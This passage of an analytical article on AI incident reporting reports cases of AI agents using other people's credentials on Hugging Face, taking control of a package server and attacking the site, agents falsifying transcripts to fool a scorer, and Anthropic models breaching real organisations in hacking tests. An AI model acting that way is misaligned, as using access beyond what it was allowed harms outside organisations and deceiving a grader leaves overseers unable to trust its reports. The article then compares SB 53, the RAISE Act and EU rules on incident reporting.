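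No investigator in the 1990s made a comparable search. It is still uncomfortable for OpenAI that more than 100 organisations had some contact with its agents that they had not agreed to. Many presumably learned of it only when OpenAI wrote to them weeks or months later. OpenAI explained that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", which describes a fault in the settings but gives little detail about what the models did without those restrictions.

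The incidents may not all be connected. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the July attack. OpenAI also says it has no evidence of a connection between that attack and an episode on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research project used exposed Hugging Face credentials. But in both cases, agents that could not get a file or finish a task in the permitted way used somebody else's credentials on the same website. Comparing the two could help identify a common cause, even if neither led to the other.

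### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's rivals have had incidents too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, starting in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the tests had been misconfigured. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

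The word "misconfigured" could mean that Anthropic had found the whole cause. If a developer tells an agent to break into a practice target and connects it to a real company by mistake, the agent may do exactly what it was told, and correcting the connection fixes most of the problem. The word would be a much less convincing explanation of OpenAI's case, because no one had told its agents to attack Hugging Face or to organise themselves through a package server.

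Anthropic treated its own incidents as more than a problem with settings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it announced that it had halted hacking tests that involved outside systems or partners and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If a wrong connection in a test had been the only fault, Anthropic would have had little reason to interrupt training.

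Reuters reported a fourth incident on 9 September. This does not necessarily mean the August measures failed, because a company that searches its old records will keep finding old incidents. A rising count of disclosures can reflect more incidents or more honest searching, and only the dates of the incidents can show which.

### What the law asks for

In each of these cases, the company decided how far to look for a cause. The laws on reporting AI incidents mostly leave that decision to the company.

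| Rule | Deadline for a report | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |
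| EU code of practice, which companies may sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | An analysis of the root cause, and any related pattern, including near misses |

The two American laws require notice of an event, and a company can comply with SB 53 in a few sentences without explaining why its model acted as it did. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027, so a state official may notice a pattern that a single company has missed. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but SB 53 defines them narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, which the July break-in did not. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk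 of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents that falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer meet that description.

The European code comes closest to supplying what was missing in 1993 and in early July. Signatories must explain the cause of a serious incident, connect it with earlier near misses, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. It is less clear how these duties apply to an unreleased model, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, however.

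Even under the code, these duties begin only when there is a serious incident. When OpenAI's staff found agents in control of the package server on 5 July, nobody outside the company had been hurt and no customer had lost a service. On a plain reading, none of these rules would have required the staff to tell a regulator, or to find out what the agents were doing there before switching the tests back on.
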